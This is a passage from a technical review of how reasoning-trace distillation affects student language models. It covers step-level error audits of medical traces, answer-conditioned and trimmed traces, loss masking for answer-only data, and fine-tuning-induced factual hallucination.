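A judge given the right answer might be more likely to mark steps wrong when they consider other options. It might also rate the original student's numbered lists above the distilled student's smooth prose, despite its instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested both possibilities on 500 questions. They hid the right answer from the judge, and in a separate test had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite each student's steps in the other's format. They also tried other judges and other ways of splitting the traces. The figures are the percentages of steps marked wrong.

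| Check | Original student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Right answer hidden from the judge | 28.8 | 46.2 | – |
| Formats exchanged | 26.1 | 47.7 | – |
| Traces split by sentence | 60.1 | 77.5 | – |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| First clinician | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second clinician | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

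The distilled student did worse in every check, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The two smaller judges add little evidence because they left more than half of the steps unlabelled. If all those steps were correct, the gap would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and almost nothing for Hunyuan. With Kimi, the gap is about 18 points whether the uncertain steps are all counted as correct or all counted as wrong.

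The two clinicians provide the best independent evidence. They labelled 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model wrote them or what Kimi had decided. The researchers weighted the results to match the full set of traces, and both clinicians found a gap of about 13 points. They agreed with each other on 81.6% of the labels, and most of the errors they marked were false medical claims rather than minor slips. They also marked a smaller share of steps as wrong than Kimi did, which suggests that Kimi marks too many, so the increase is better established than the 50.3% rate.

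### Changing the data, the teacher and the student

When the teacher kept failing a question, the researchers gave it the right option as a hint, as in *STaR*. This produced 870 of the training traces (4.3%).

The researchers trained another student without these 870 traces and tested it on 500 questions. The average gap per question fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so the traces appear to account for about a quarter of it. The confidence interval for this 4.2-point reduction, 2.0 to 6.4, covers variation between questions but not between training runs. Each student was trained only once, so some of the reduction could come from chance differences between runs.

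A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, caused less damage. Its student had 41.1% of steps flagged, but the student's majority-vote accuracy also rose less, to 78.8%. Both effects were smaller even though the teacher was shown the answer for 11% of its traces. This might be because the teacher was weaker, or because it came from the same model family as the student and wrote traces closer to the student's own.

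The researchers then trained other students on the original teacher's traces. The table gives results on 500 questions, with accuracy based on one trace per question.

| Student | Answer accuracy | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 → 74.4 | 29.7 → 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |

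Larger Qwen students were less affected, but their traces still got worse. Traces also got worse on other medical tests. On MedMCQA, the distilled Qwen3-8B was no more accurate than the original, but the share of flagged steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On MedBullets5, a set of harder clinical cases, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, but the share of flagged text segments also rose, from 65.5% to 78.4%.

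### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Mistral-7B was the exception, with better answers and fewer flagged steps. Jiang and colleagues argue that it began with so little medical competence that the teacher's traces taught it things it lacked. But after training, the judge's verdict was uncertain for 14.9% of Mistral-7B's steps, up from 0.1%. If all of those steps were wrong, its error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training.

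*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a clearer improvement in medical traces. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B, then used GPT-4o to extract the medical claim in each step and compare it with textbook passages. Across five medical tests, the share of steps that agreed with the passages rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. However, each step contributed less to the right answer, as measured by how much it improved another model's prediction of that answer. The average gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

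This result and the one for Mistral suggest that traces may improve when the student starts with little of the required ability. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and defined an accurate step differently. Prior training may also matter. A student already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly on mathematics and programming, reached only 56.5% agreement after similar medical training.

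In mathematics, the effect was much smaller. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate Qwen3-8B student on traces for GSM8K word problems. Its accuracy barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.6%, while flagged steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The teacher's rate was 8.8%, so the student was imitating traces less accurate than its original ones. That alone could explain part of the increase. On ARC-Challenge, school science questions the student could already answer well, flagged steps fell from 9.2% to 8.6%.

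Jiang and colleagues think the risk depends on how closely the answer constrains the steps. A wrong number in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer. In medicine, a false claim about one disease may not affect whether the model picks the right diagnosis. Their interpretation fits the results, but they did not vary the connection between steps and answers within a single task.

### Copying the form of expert reasoning

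A student model can learn the form of a teacher's traces much faster than it can learn what the teacher knows. Suppose a teacher writes thousands of traces about football, and many begin by naming a tournament's host. The pattern "[country] hosted the [year] tournament" appears often, so training makes it highly probable, but each particular host may appear only once or twice. The student therefore learns to name a host when asked about the 1962 World Cup. If it hasn't learned that the host was Chile, it writes whichever country seems most likely.

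The same thing could happen when the teacher rules out a disease in a medical trace. The teacher gives a specific and usually accurate reason, and the student learns to give a specific reason at that point. On a new question, the student gives one whether or not it knows the relevant fact.

Before reasoning models, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied imitation using ordinary responses rather than traces. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but fine-tuning did not improve that model's accuracy on the factual questions in Natural Questions. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed the errors. Training on about 6,000 question-answer pairs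 written to resemble Natural Questions did raise accuracy substantially, so imitation can improve factual answers when the training data closely match the test.

The medical results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Larger Qwen students, which presumably know more medicine, had smaller increases in errors. But a lack of knowledge should have hurt Mistral-7B most, and its traces seemed to improve. The explanation fits Mistral only if its gain in basic competence outweighed the new errors.

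Jiang and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations. One is that the distilled student chose an answer first and then invented reasons for it. That should have raised the probability it gave to its eventual answer before writing the trace, but this probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the student settled on an answer later in the trace. The other explanation is that the student stopped expressing doubt. It used cautious wording about as often as before, and its cautious steps were still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than the others. But because errors had become more common throughout, the same amount of caution now gave readers too little warning.

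Learning from the teacher may also make the student less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using short factual answers without traces. When they trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

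Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the names were random codes, learning a million facts lowered it by no more than 4 points. Both sets should have done similar damage if the model had simply learned to answer whether or not it knew, or if it had run out of room for facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

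Medical traces contain many similar diseases, drugs and symptoms, so the same interference could occur there. Jiang and colleagues did not test for it. One could do so by asking the original and distilled students separately about each fact that the distilled student's traces got wrong. If only the original student answered correctly, training had probably damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to recall it. If both answered correctly, the problem would lie in how the distilled student writes its traces. If neither did, the distilled student would be making claims about things it had never known, as the explanation based on copied form predicts.

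## Among traces with right answers, which are better to train on?

Two traces that reach the same right answer can have very different effects on a student model trained on them. Checking the final answer does not show whether the trace's writer had the answer beforehand, whether the trace continued after reaching it, how often the trace changed direction, or whether its length and wording suit the student. Researchers have tested all four properties, mostly in mathematics.

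### Traces written toward a known answer

When a model keeps failing a problem, developers often show it the answer and ask for a trace that leads there, as in *STaR*. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much training on such traces hurts accuracy. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. For each problem, the researchers kept one trace with the right answer from each prompt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

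| Test | Answer hidden from the writer | Answer shown to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The loss reached about 27 points on the AIME problems. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so the answer-hidden traces left it unchanged and the answer-shown traces made it worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model with more room to improve, rose from 79.6% to 89.7% with answer-hidden traces, but only to 82.4% with answer-shown ones.

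Most of the damage came from the instruction rather than from seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer at the end, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500, up from 78.9% with the original instruction. Two more neutral prompts gave 93.7% and 94.3%, close to the 95.1% for traces written without the answer.

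A model that has to justify a known answer can start from that answer. In the football example, it might open with "The answer should be Uruguay" and then look for support, which doesn't help a student that doesn't yet know the answer. In the experiment, 47% of the answer-shown traces stated the answer in their first fifth, compared with 27% of the answer-hidden ones. The student picked up this habit and more often failed to finish, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems instead of 0.4%. Training on such traces may also make the student express too little uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that models express less uncertainty when they can see a correct solution. Asking them to include uncertainty partly restored it and made their responses about 65% longer.

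Lee and colleagues then split the answer-shown traces. Training on the 438 that stated the answer early gave 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for the other 497. Deleting the line where each early trace first stated the answer raised the 64.2% to 88.8%. But an early mention is not harmful in itself. Nearly half of the answer-hidden traces for the same 438 problems also mentioned the answer early, and training on those gave 94.0%. Filtering on how a trace was produced is therefore safer than filtering on where the answer first appears.

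Length does not explain the loss either, because answer-hidden traces cut to the length of the answer-shown ones still gave 95.0%. Programming scores also fell, by about 9 points on two tests. Scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and GPQA, which are closer to tests of knowledge, did not reliably differ. But the training traces were about mathematics, so this result does not show that answer-shown traces about facts are safe. In the medical study described earlier, answer-shown traces seemed to add to the student's wrong steps.

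Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found a case where showing the answer helps. Their questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. When the student, Qwen3-8B, failed a training question, a larger model repaired its attempt using the passages and the correct answer. Leaving out these repairs lowered the trained student's score from 68.6% to 62.6% on one test of transfer to other questions and from 63.3% to 57.6% on another. The score barely changed on the test that matched the training data. The passages may explain the benefit, since they let the larger model look for real support instead of inventing it. The repairs also came from a stronger model than the student, unlike the traces in Lee and colleagues' main experiment.

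### Reasoning that continues after the conclusion

In long traces, the model often continues after reaching an answer, rechecking its work or trying another method. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. This extra text therefore has some value when a model solves a problem, but it may still be poor training data for a student model.

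He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, tested this by deleting reasoning from traces. They sampled 4,780 mathematics traces with right answers from two teacher models. A language model marked the point where each trace had sufficiently supported its answer and removed the reasoning after it. It kept the final answer and rewrote nothing.

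Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.3% to 45.7% with one teacher's traces and from 41.1% to 49.8% with the other's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only about 2 points with each, mostly from two or three problems in a 40-problem competition. The benefit is therefore well supported only for the Llama model.

To test whether shorter traces were enough, the researchers cut endings of similar average length without regard to content. The Llama student scored 29.0% after training on these traces, well below the 41.1% it reached with the full ones. Where the cut falls clearly matters, but this comparison can't rule out some benefit from shorter traces, because the random cuts also removed steps the student needed.

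He and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how predictable the right answer was at each point in a trace. The answer became easier to predict as useful reasoning accumulated, then harder as more text followed the conclusion. The first sentences after the conclusion were also hard to predict, and under the standard loss such sentences strongly influence training even though they add little to the solution. The students may also have learned when to stop, since the Llama student's responses became 45% to 61% shorter.

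The same Llama student also did better on six MMLU subjects, including clinical knowledge, after training on traces trimmed by a small model that imitated the original editor. But He and colleagues did not trim any traces about facts.

### Traces that keep changing direction

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), on the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. Every trace reached the right answer. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

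| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Neither training the students for longer nor letting them write longer answers closed the gap. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the gap to branching, where a trace starts a new idea instead of developing the current one. A language model labelled 33.3% of R1's steps as new proposals, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. R1 also followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, and R1's students did this more often than gpt-oss's students. Removing a random tenth of the steps from each trace hurt gpt-oss's students more than R1's, which suggests that more of R1's steps were unnecessary.

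The researchers then ranked the R1 traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its AIME 2025 score from 54.0% to 59.1% and its average across five tests from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the half with the most gave an average of 56.2%. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so the filter does more than remove long traces.

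The 2.2-point average gain is a better guide to what the filter can do than the 5.1-point gain on AIME, which is the largest single result for this student. The average gain closes less than half of the gap with gpt-oss, so other differences between the teachers probably matter too. The best cut-off also varied, and for Qwen2.5-7B, dropping a tenth of the traces worked slightly better than dropping half.

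This filter could be risky for factual questions because it might drop traces that list related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found helpful for recall. "Perhaps" can also express justified doubt, so a student model trained on traces that rarely contain the word might learn to sound certain when it should abstain.

Student models can inherit habits from their teachers that don't affect ordinary test scores. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) took questions a model could already solve, inserted its reasoning about a different question into the trace, and measured how often it recovered from the distraction. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time, compared with 79.7% for QwQ-32B. Small students of AM-Thinking-32B also recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B, although they had learned only from correct traces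 and scored similarly on benchmarks.

### Length, perplexity and fit to the student

Some developers choose traces that the student already finds easy to predict. They measure this with perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss L and the number of tokens N:

perplexity = exp(L / N).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2. A text with low perplexity is close to what the student might write itself, but it isn't necessarily useful to learn from. In the comparison of R1 and gpt-oss, the R1 traces had lower training loss but produced worse students. They contained more routine tokens, which lowered the average loss without teaching the students much.

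Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, tested perplexity and length on a task outside mathematics. A model reads a text that mentions two events and decides whether one caused the other. Small models say yes far too often. In one example, a lawyer argues that an actress should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge approves her placement, and the untrained model claims that the argument caused the approval. The researchers define a causal hallucination rate:

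CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs.

A model that always answers yes has a CHR of 100 points. Random guessing gives a CHR of about 0, so a low CHR is a good sign only if average accuracy is also high.

Zhao and Yan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on three sets of traces with right answers. They also had the student rewrite each trace in its own words before training on it.

| Writer of the traces | Average tokens | Perplexity | CHR | CHR after rewriting |
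|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 84.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 242 | 2.76 | 59.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 317 | 2.35 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shown longer examples | 482 | 3.43 | 30.6 | 24.4 |

The longest traces had the highest perplexity and the lowest hallucination rate. Zhao and Yan credit their fuller explanations of the text and additional reasoning steps, but the writer or its prompt also changed between the sets of traces being compared. In a separate comparison, training on the lower-perplexity trace for each question gave a CHR of 39.3, worse than the 34.1 from training only on Llama's traces.

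Rewriting helped with the shortest and longest traces but not with the middle set. Zhao and Yan conclude that rewriting works only if it does not raise perplexity. That explanation is doubtful because perplexity changed by only 0.01 in each case. A revised prompt did bring the middle set down to 33.8.

Their final method uses the longest kind of trace, rewritten by the student. The next table compares it with fine-tuning on only "yes" and "no" labels, using five splits of the data. The accuracies on each kind of pair follow from the reported CHR and average accuracy.

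| Training | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | Average | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 11.2% | 53.0% | 83.5 |
| Labels only | 90.1% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 66.7 |
| Long, rewritten traces | 69.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% | 6.3 |

Training on the labels made surprisingly little difference, given that about 70% of the training pairs were not causal. Zhao and Yan explain this by the lack of intermediate reasoning in a label, which means it doesn't show the student how to distinguish a cause from an event that merely came first. A simpler possible explanation is that the model trained too little on the labels. It went through the data only once, and a label provides far fewer tokens to learn from than a trace of several hundred, so more training might have worked better.

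Training on the long traces without rewriting them also greatly reduced the CHR, but average accuracy was only 56.5%, about the same as training on labels. Those traces mainly made the student answer "no" more often, and only the rewritten ones made it clearly better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The full method also worked on two other datasets, but Zhao and Yan tested it only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their tests measure whether a model makes claims that a supplied text does not support, not whether it remembers facts.

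*Beyond the Answer* provides further evidence for training on traces close to the student's own writing. When the larger model wrote new traces without seeing the student's drafts, the student's score on one transfer test fell from 68.6% to 48.3%.

Longer traces do not suit every small student model. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 20,480 mathematics traces with right answers. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on a wide range of tasks, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse and kept writing long responses. This may be compatible with Zhao and Yan's result, because their long traces were about 480 tokens, while Ren and colleagues allowed up to 16,384.

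The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the hallucination test HaluEval also rose, from 54.7% to 72.8%. Training on traces from a simple arithmetic puzzle raised it to 72.3%, so new factual knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain. The model had only been pretrained before this, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow the test's instructions.

### A practical order of checks

None of these studies combined all the checks, so the order below is a judgement based on cost and strength of evidence.

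1. **Find out how each trace was produced.** If the writer worked toward a known answer, generate the trace again without the answer, or at least ask for a derivation first. The evidence of harm is strongest in mathematics and programming. For questions with supplied documents, repairs that use the answer may be worth keeping.
2. **Remove reasoning after the conclusion.** Researchers have tested this only on mathematics traces, with a large benefit for one student and a small one for another.
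3. **Try dropping the traces that branch most.** This too has been tested only in mathematics, and it could remove useful recall or honest doubt from factual traces.
4. **Compare lengths and wordings on the intended student.** The evidence covers mathematics, causal links and questions about supplied documents, and the best length varies. The trial should not be too short, because Ren and colleagues found that performance on other tasks can fall early in training and later recover.
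5. **For factual data, check the statements against a source.** Trace B in the football example could pass every earlier check despite its false host country, since it stops at its conclusion and never changes direction.

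## What happens when the training data contain answers but no reasoning?

Many datasets contain only questions and answers, so a developer has no reasoning traces to select or check. Such data lack information that helps a model learn multi-step procedures, and training on them can also teach a reasoning model to stop writing traces. A developer can reduce the second problem by changing the loss, or can have another model write the missing traces.

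### Why a trace carries more information

Suppose a calculation starts at 3 and adds 4 ten times, ending at 43. The trace (3, 7, 11, …, 43) contains ten examples of the rule, but a student that sees only answers could instead learn to add 3 to odd numbers and 5 to even ones. Both rules add 8 every two steps, so they always give the same answer after ten steps. After eleven steps, one gives 47 and the other 46.

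A model can also reuse steps in new problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one. To find 7 × 23, a model can work out 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 3 = 21 and 140 + 21 = 161. A model that has practised only these simple operations can chain them to solve larger problems, while a model that answers directly may have to learn the larger multiplications.

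Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, calculated how many training examples a student needs. In their model, a fixed rule produces T tokens one after another, and the last token is the answer. The student sees either all T tokens or only the last, and its test is to predict the last token for new questions. If the student sees full traces, the number of examples it needs is at most

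(c / ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the error rate it may have, δ is the probability that it misses this target, and c depends on the set of rules it has to choose from. T does not appear, so longer reasoning requires no more examples. With answers only, the number can grow in proportion to T, stay constant, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules. Traces therefore help a great deal in some cases and very little in others.

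The result assumes that one rule generates every trace without error, that the set of possible rules is limited (it has finite VC dimension), and that each question has one right answer. It also measures data in examples rather than tokens, and an example with a trace contains T tokens to learn from instead of one. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a student that learns from one question at a time and tries to make few mistakes. In simulations of a small learning problem, *CoT Information* (2025) found that traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

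*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) examines how much trace data a student model needs to continue a procedure for longer than its examples did. The task is linear regression, in which the student estimates D unknown weights from L data points. Each teacher trace shows K steps of gradient descent, which improves an estimate a little at a time. The student learns to predict the next estimate, then repeatedly applies what it has learned to its own output.

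With M training tasks, the amount of trace data is

φ = M(K − 1) / D.

The first step doesn't count because it starts from an estimate of zero, so the student can't learn from it how to use an existing estimate. The student learns the exact procedure if φ is greater than both 1 and D/L. For 100 weights and at least 100 data points per task, that takes more than 100 traces of two steps or more than 10 traces of eleven steps. With 50 data points per task, it takes twice as many traces.

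When L is smaller than D, a moderate amount of trace data can be worse than very little. A student with little data adds nearly the same correction at every step, and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With somewhat more data, it learns to build on its current estimate, but incorrectly, which multiplies the error at each step. It becomes stable only with still more data. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why Ren and colleagues' models got worse early in training and then recovered. The theory matches that result only loosely, because it compares students fully trained on different amounts of data, not one student at different points in training.

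This analysis assumes error-free traces, random data, very large problems and a simplified attention model with only one trainable matrix. Simulations with fully trained attention models showed the same dip at intermediate amounts of data. The paper doesn't compare traces with answers alone.

All of these theories concern procedures with steps that a model can reuse, so they don't apply to recalling an isolated fact, such as who won the first World Cup.

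### Reasoning models that stop writing traces

In May 2026, Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions with answers but no reasoning traces. They then tested each model on 256 other chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K word problems and 256 programming problems. None of these tests isolates factual recall.

The researchers counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. This is a check of format, and a valid trace can still be false. They used two measures:

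- The valid reasoning rate is the share of all responses that contain a valid trace.
- Accuracy conditional on valid reasoning is the share of correct answers among only those responses.

Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy followed by the valid reasoning rate, both in percent. Standard fine-tuning used each model's default format for examples without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Test | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Empty trace masked | Traces added by GPT-5-mini |
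|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9 / 73.0 | 54.1 / 0 | 42.8 / 81.4 | 50.8 / 99.2 |
| | GSM8K | 95.3 / 98.4 | 79.5 / 60.2 | 96.5 / 99.8 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8 / 83.6 | 19.9 / 59.2 | 20.7 / 61.9 | 10.9 / 23.6 |
| | GSM8K | 96.5 / 99.6 | 41.4 / 44.9 | 64.8 / 69.3 | 21.1 / 21.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chemistry | 32.4 / 57.4 | 54.5 / 0.2 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 55.3 / 98.2 |
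| | GSM8K | 85.9 / 93.8 | 69.9 / 58.6 | 71.7 / 100 | 68.4 / 100 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0 / 73.0 | 53.5 / 0 | 44.3 / 75.4 | 44.7 / 97.9 |
| | GSM8K | 94.5 / 100 | 92.4 / 99.4 | 94.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 |

After standard fine-tuning, three of the four models almost never wrote a valid reasoning trace for a chemistry question. Their accuracy still rose by about 20 points or more, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the problem.

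On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy fell by 16 points, while its accuracy on responses with valid reasoning rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.4%. Twist and colleagues take this to mean that the model still reasons well but does so less often. But the drop may have come mostly from unfinished responses rather than from skipped reasoning. The trace was empty in 21.7% of responses and unfinished in 18.2%. If the unfinished responses all counted as wrong, Qwen3-8B answered about nine in ten of the questions with empty traces correctly, and the unfinished responses accounted for nearly all of the loss. The Llama model's accuracy on responses with valid reasoning did fall, from 89.2% to 76.0%.

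Conditional accuracy can also mislead if a model keeps writing traces mainly for easy questions. In a small audit of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces, GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 correct before training and 92 of 100 afterwards.

A developer can represent a missing trace with an empty pair of tags or leave the tags out, and this choice made a large difference to the valid reasoning rate. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's rate was 60.2% with empty tags and 96.3% without tags. The Llama model's rate was 100% with empty tags and 58.6% without them.

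The chemistry responses in the training data also explained each answer before stating it, but outside the trace. A model that stopped writing traces could therefore still reason in its response, which may be why chemistry accuracy held up so well. The experiment shows the effect of missing traces, but not of training on answers with no reasoning at all.

### How loss masking preserves the trace

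Masking prevents training from teaching the model that a trace should be empty. It works as follows:

1. The training text contains the question, an opening tag, a closing tag and the response.
2. Under the standard loss, training makes the closing tag more probable immediately after the opening one. A reasoning model normally writes a trace there, so it considers the closing tag very unlikely, and unlikely tokens influence training most.
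3. Masking sets the weight m to 0 for the empty trace, so training no longer pushes the model to close the trace at once.
4. The response keeps a weight of 1, so the model still learns from it.
5. When the model later receives a new question, it can open a trace and fill it as it did before.

This protection is incomplete because the model uses the same parameters for traces and responses. The model is also trained to respond after an empty trace, although in use it normally responds after a full one. Masking restored nearly all valid traces on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, but only some for Olmo-3-7B. The three models that lost their chemistry traces under standard fine-tuning kept most of them with masking, but improved less on chemistry.

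Adding reasoning traces from GPT-5-mini gave these three models the highest rates of valid reasoning on chemistry. GPT-5-mini had seen the answers when it wrote the traces, and training on traces written this way can harm student models in mathematics. Olmo-3-7B did worst with these traces, usually because it stopped generating before closing its own reasoning trace.

### Answering from documents that disagree

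*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without reasoning traces on a task closer to factual reliability. The model receives a question and about five documents, which may conflict, be out of date or lack the answer. It must answer with citations or refuse if the evidence is insufficient. The task tests the use of supplied evidence rather than memory.

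The training traces record whether each document supports an answer, then what type of disagreement exists among the documents, such as outdated information or a difference of opinion. The researchers trained one version each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with these traces and another on the final responses alone. They tested both versions on 736 questions, 128 of which required a refusal.

Two measures matter most here. Factual grounding is the share of claims that a suitable document supports and the response cites. Refusal F1 combines precision (the share of refusals that were necessary) with recall (the share of necessary refusals that the model made):

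F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows results in percent under the minimal prompt, which has 40 words of instructions. For questions with a single correct answer, recall of the right answer is the share of responses that give that answer as their own conclusion.

| Measure | Llama, answers only | Llama, with traces | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
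| Factual grounding | 71.83 | 85.74 | 68.34 | 83.75 |
| Refusal F1 | 79.60 | 93.38 | 74.31 | 88.12 |
| Refusal precision | 69.59 | 88.19 | 66.88 | 86.47 |
| Refusal recall | 92.97 | 99.22 | 83.59 | 89.84 |
| Recall of the right answer | 69.64 | 71.36 | 61.27 | 68.58 |

Compared with answer-only training, training with traces improved factual grounding by 13.92 points for Llama and 15.41 for Qwen, and refusal F1 by about 14 points for both. The main change in refusals was that the models declined fewer answerable questions. The percentages imply that Llama wrongly refused 52 of the 608 answerable questions after answer-only training and 17 after training with traces, while Qwen's count fell from 53 to 18. If each wrong refusal scores zero for factual grounding, this drop accounts for about 4 points of each model's improvement, leaving 10 to 12 points in the responses that do answer. Llama's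 gain in recall of the right answer is too small to distinguish from noise.

The two kinds of training differed in more than the trace. The versions with traces had 27 extra examples for Qwen and 48 for Llama, or 3% to 6% more. Though few, these extra examples were all answerable questions, which could have discouraged unnecessary refusals. The versions with traces also trained on 22% to 29% more rows of text, including separate exercises in judging documents and classifying conflicts. In addition, the traces contain labels that the final answers lack. Mishra and colleagues have not yet trained models on the same labels without a written trace, which would separate these effects.

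The prompt also affects the scores. The two versions can be compared directly only under the minimal prompt, because it is the only one they share. That prompt doesn't describe the citation format, so a good grounding score depends on having learned to cite during training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% on factual grounding under the minimal prompt and 85.1% under a detailed one. After training with traces, it scored 81.2% under the detailed prompt. Under every prompt, however, models trained with traces were better than untuned models at deciding when to refuse.

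Training on reasoning traces doesn't always help models work from supplied text. Bhambri and colleagues found that small models answered questions about overlapping events better after training without traces than after training on correct traces. But Zhao and Yan found that labels alone improved a small model's ability to judge causes much less than long traces in its own words did.

### Answers the model does not know

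Training on answers can also teach a model facts it didn't know, which creates a separate risk. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and other researchers found that fine-tuning models on new facts caused them to miss questions they had previously answered correctly. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cites evidence that the problem grows with the share of new knowledge in the training data.

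When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment, they first asked the model each question with several prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was, and left out the cases in between. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%. The 15-point decline described earlier began only as the model started to learn the unknown facts.

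One of two tested remedies updates only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freezes the rest of the network. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set ended at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after standard training, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while limiting other changes. The researchers trained the model for one pass over the known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard training. On ordinary instruction data, self-distillation reduced the decline from 7.4 points to 1.7.

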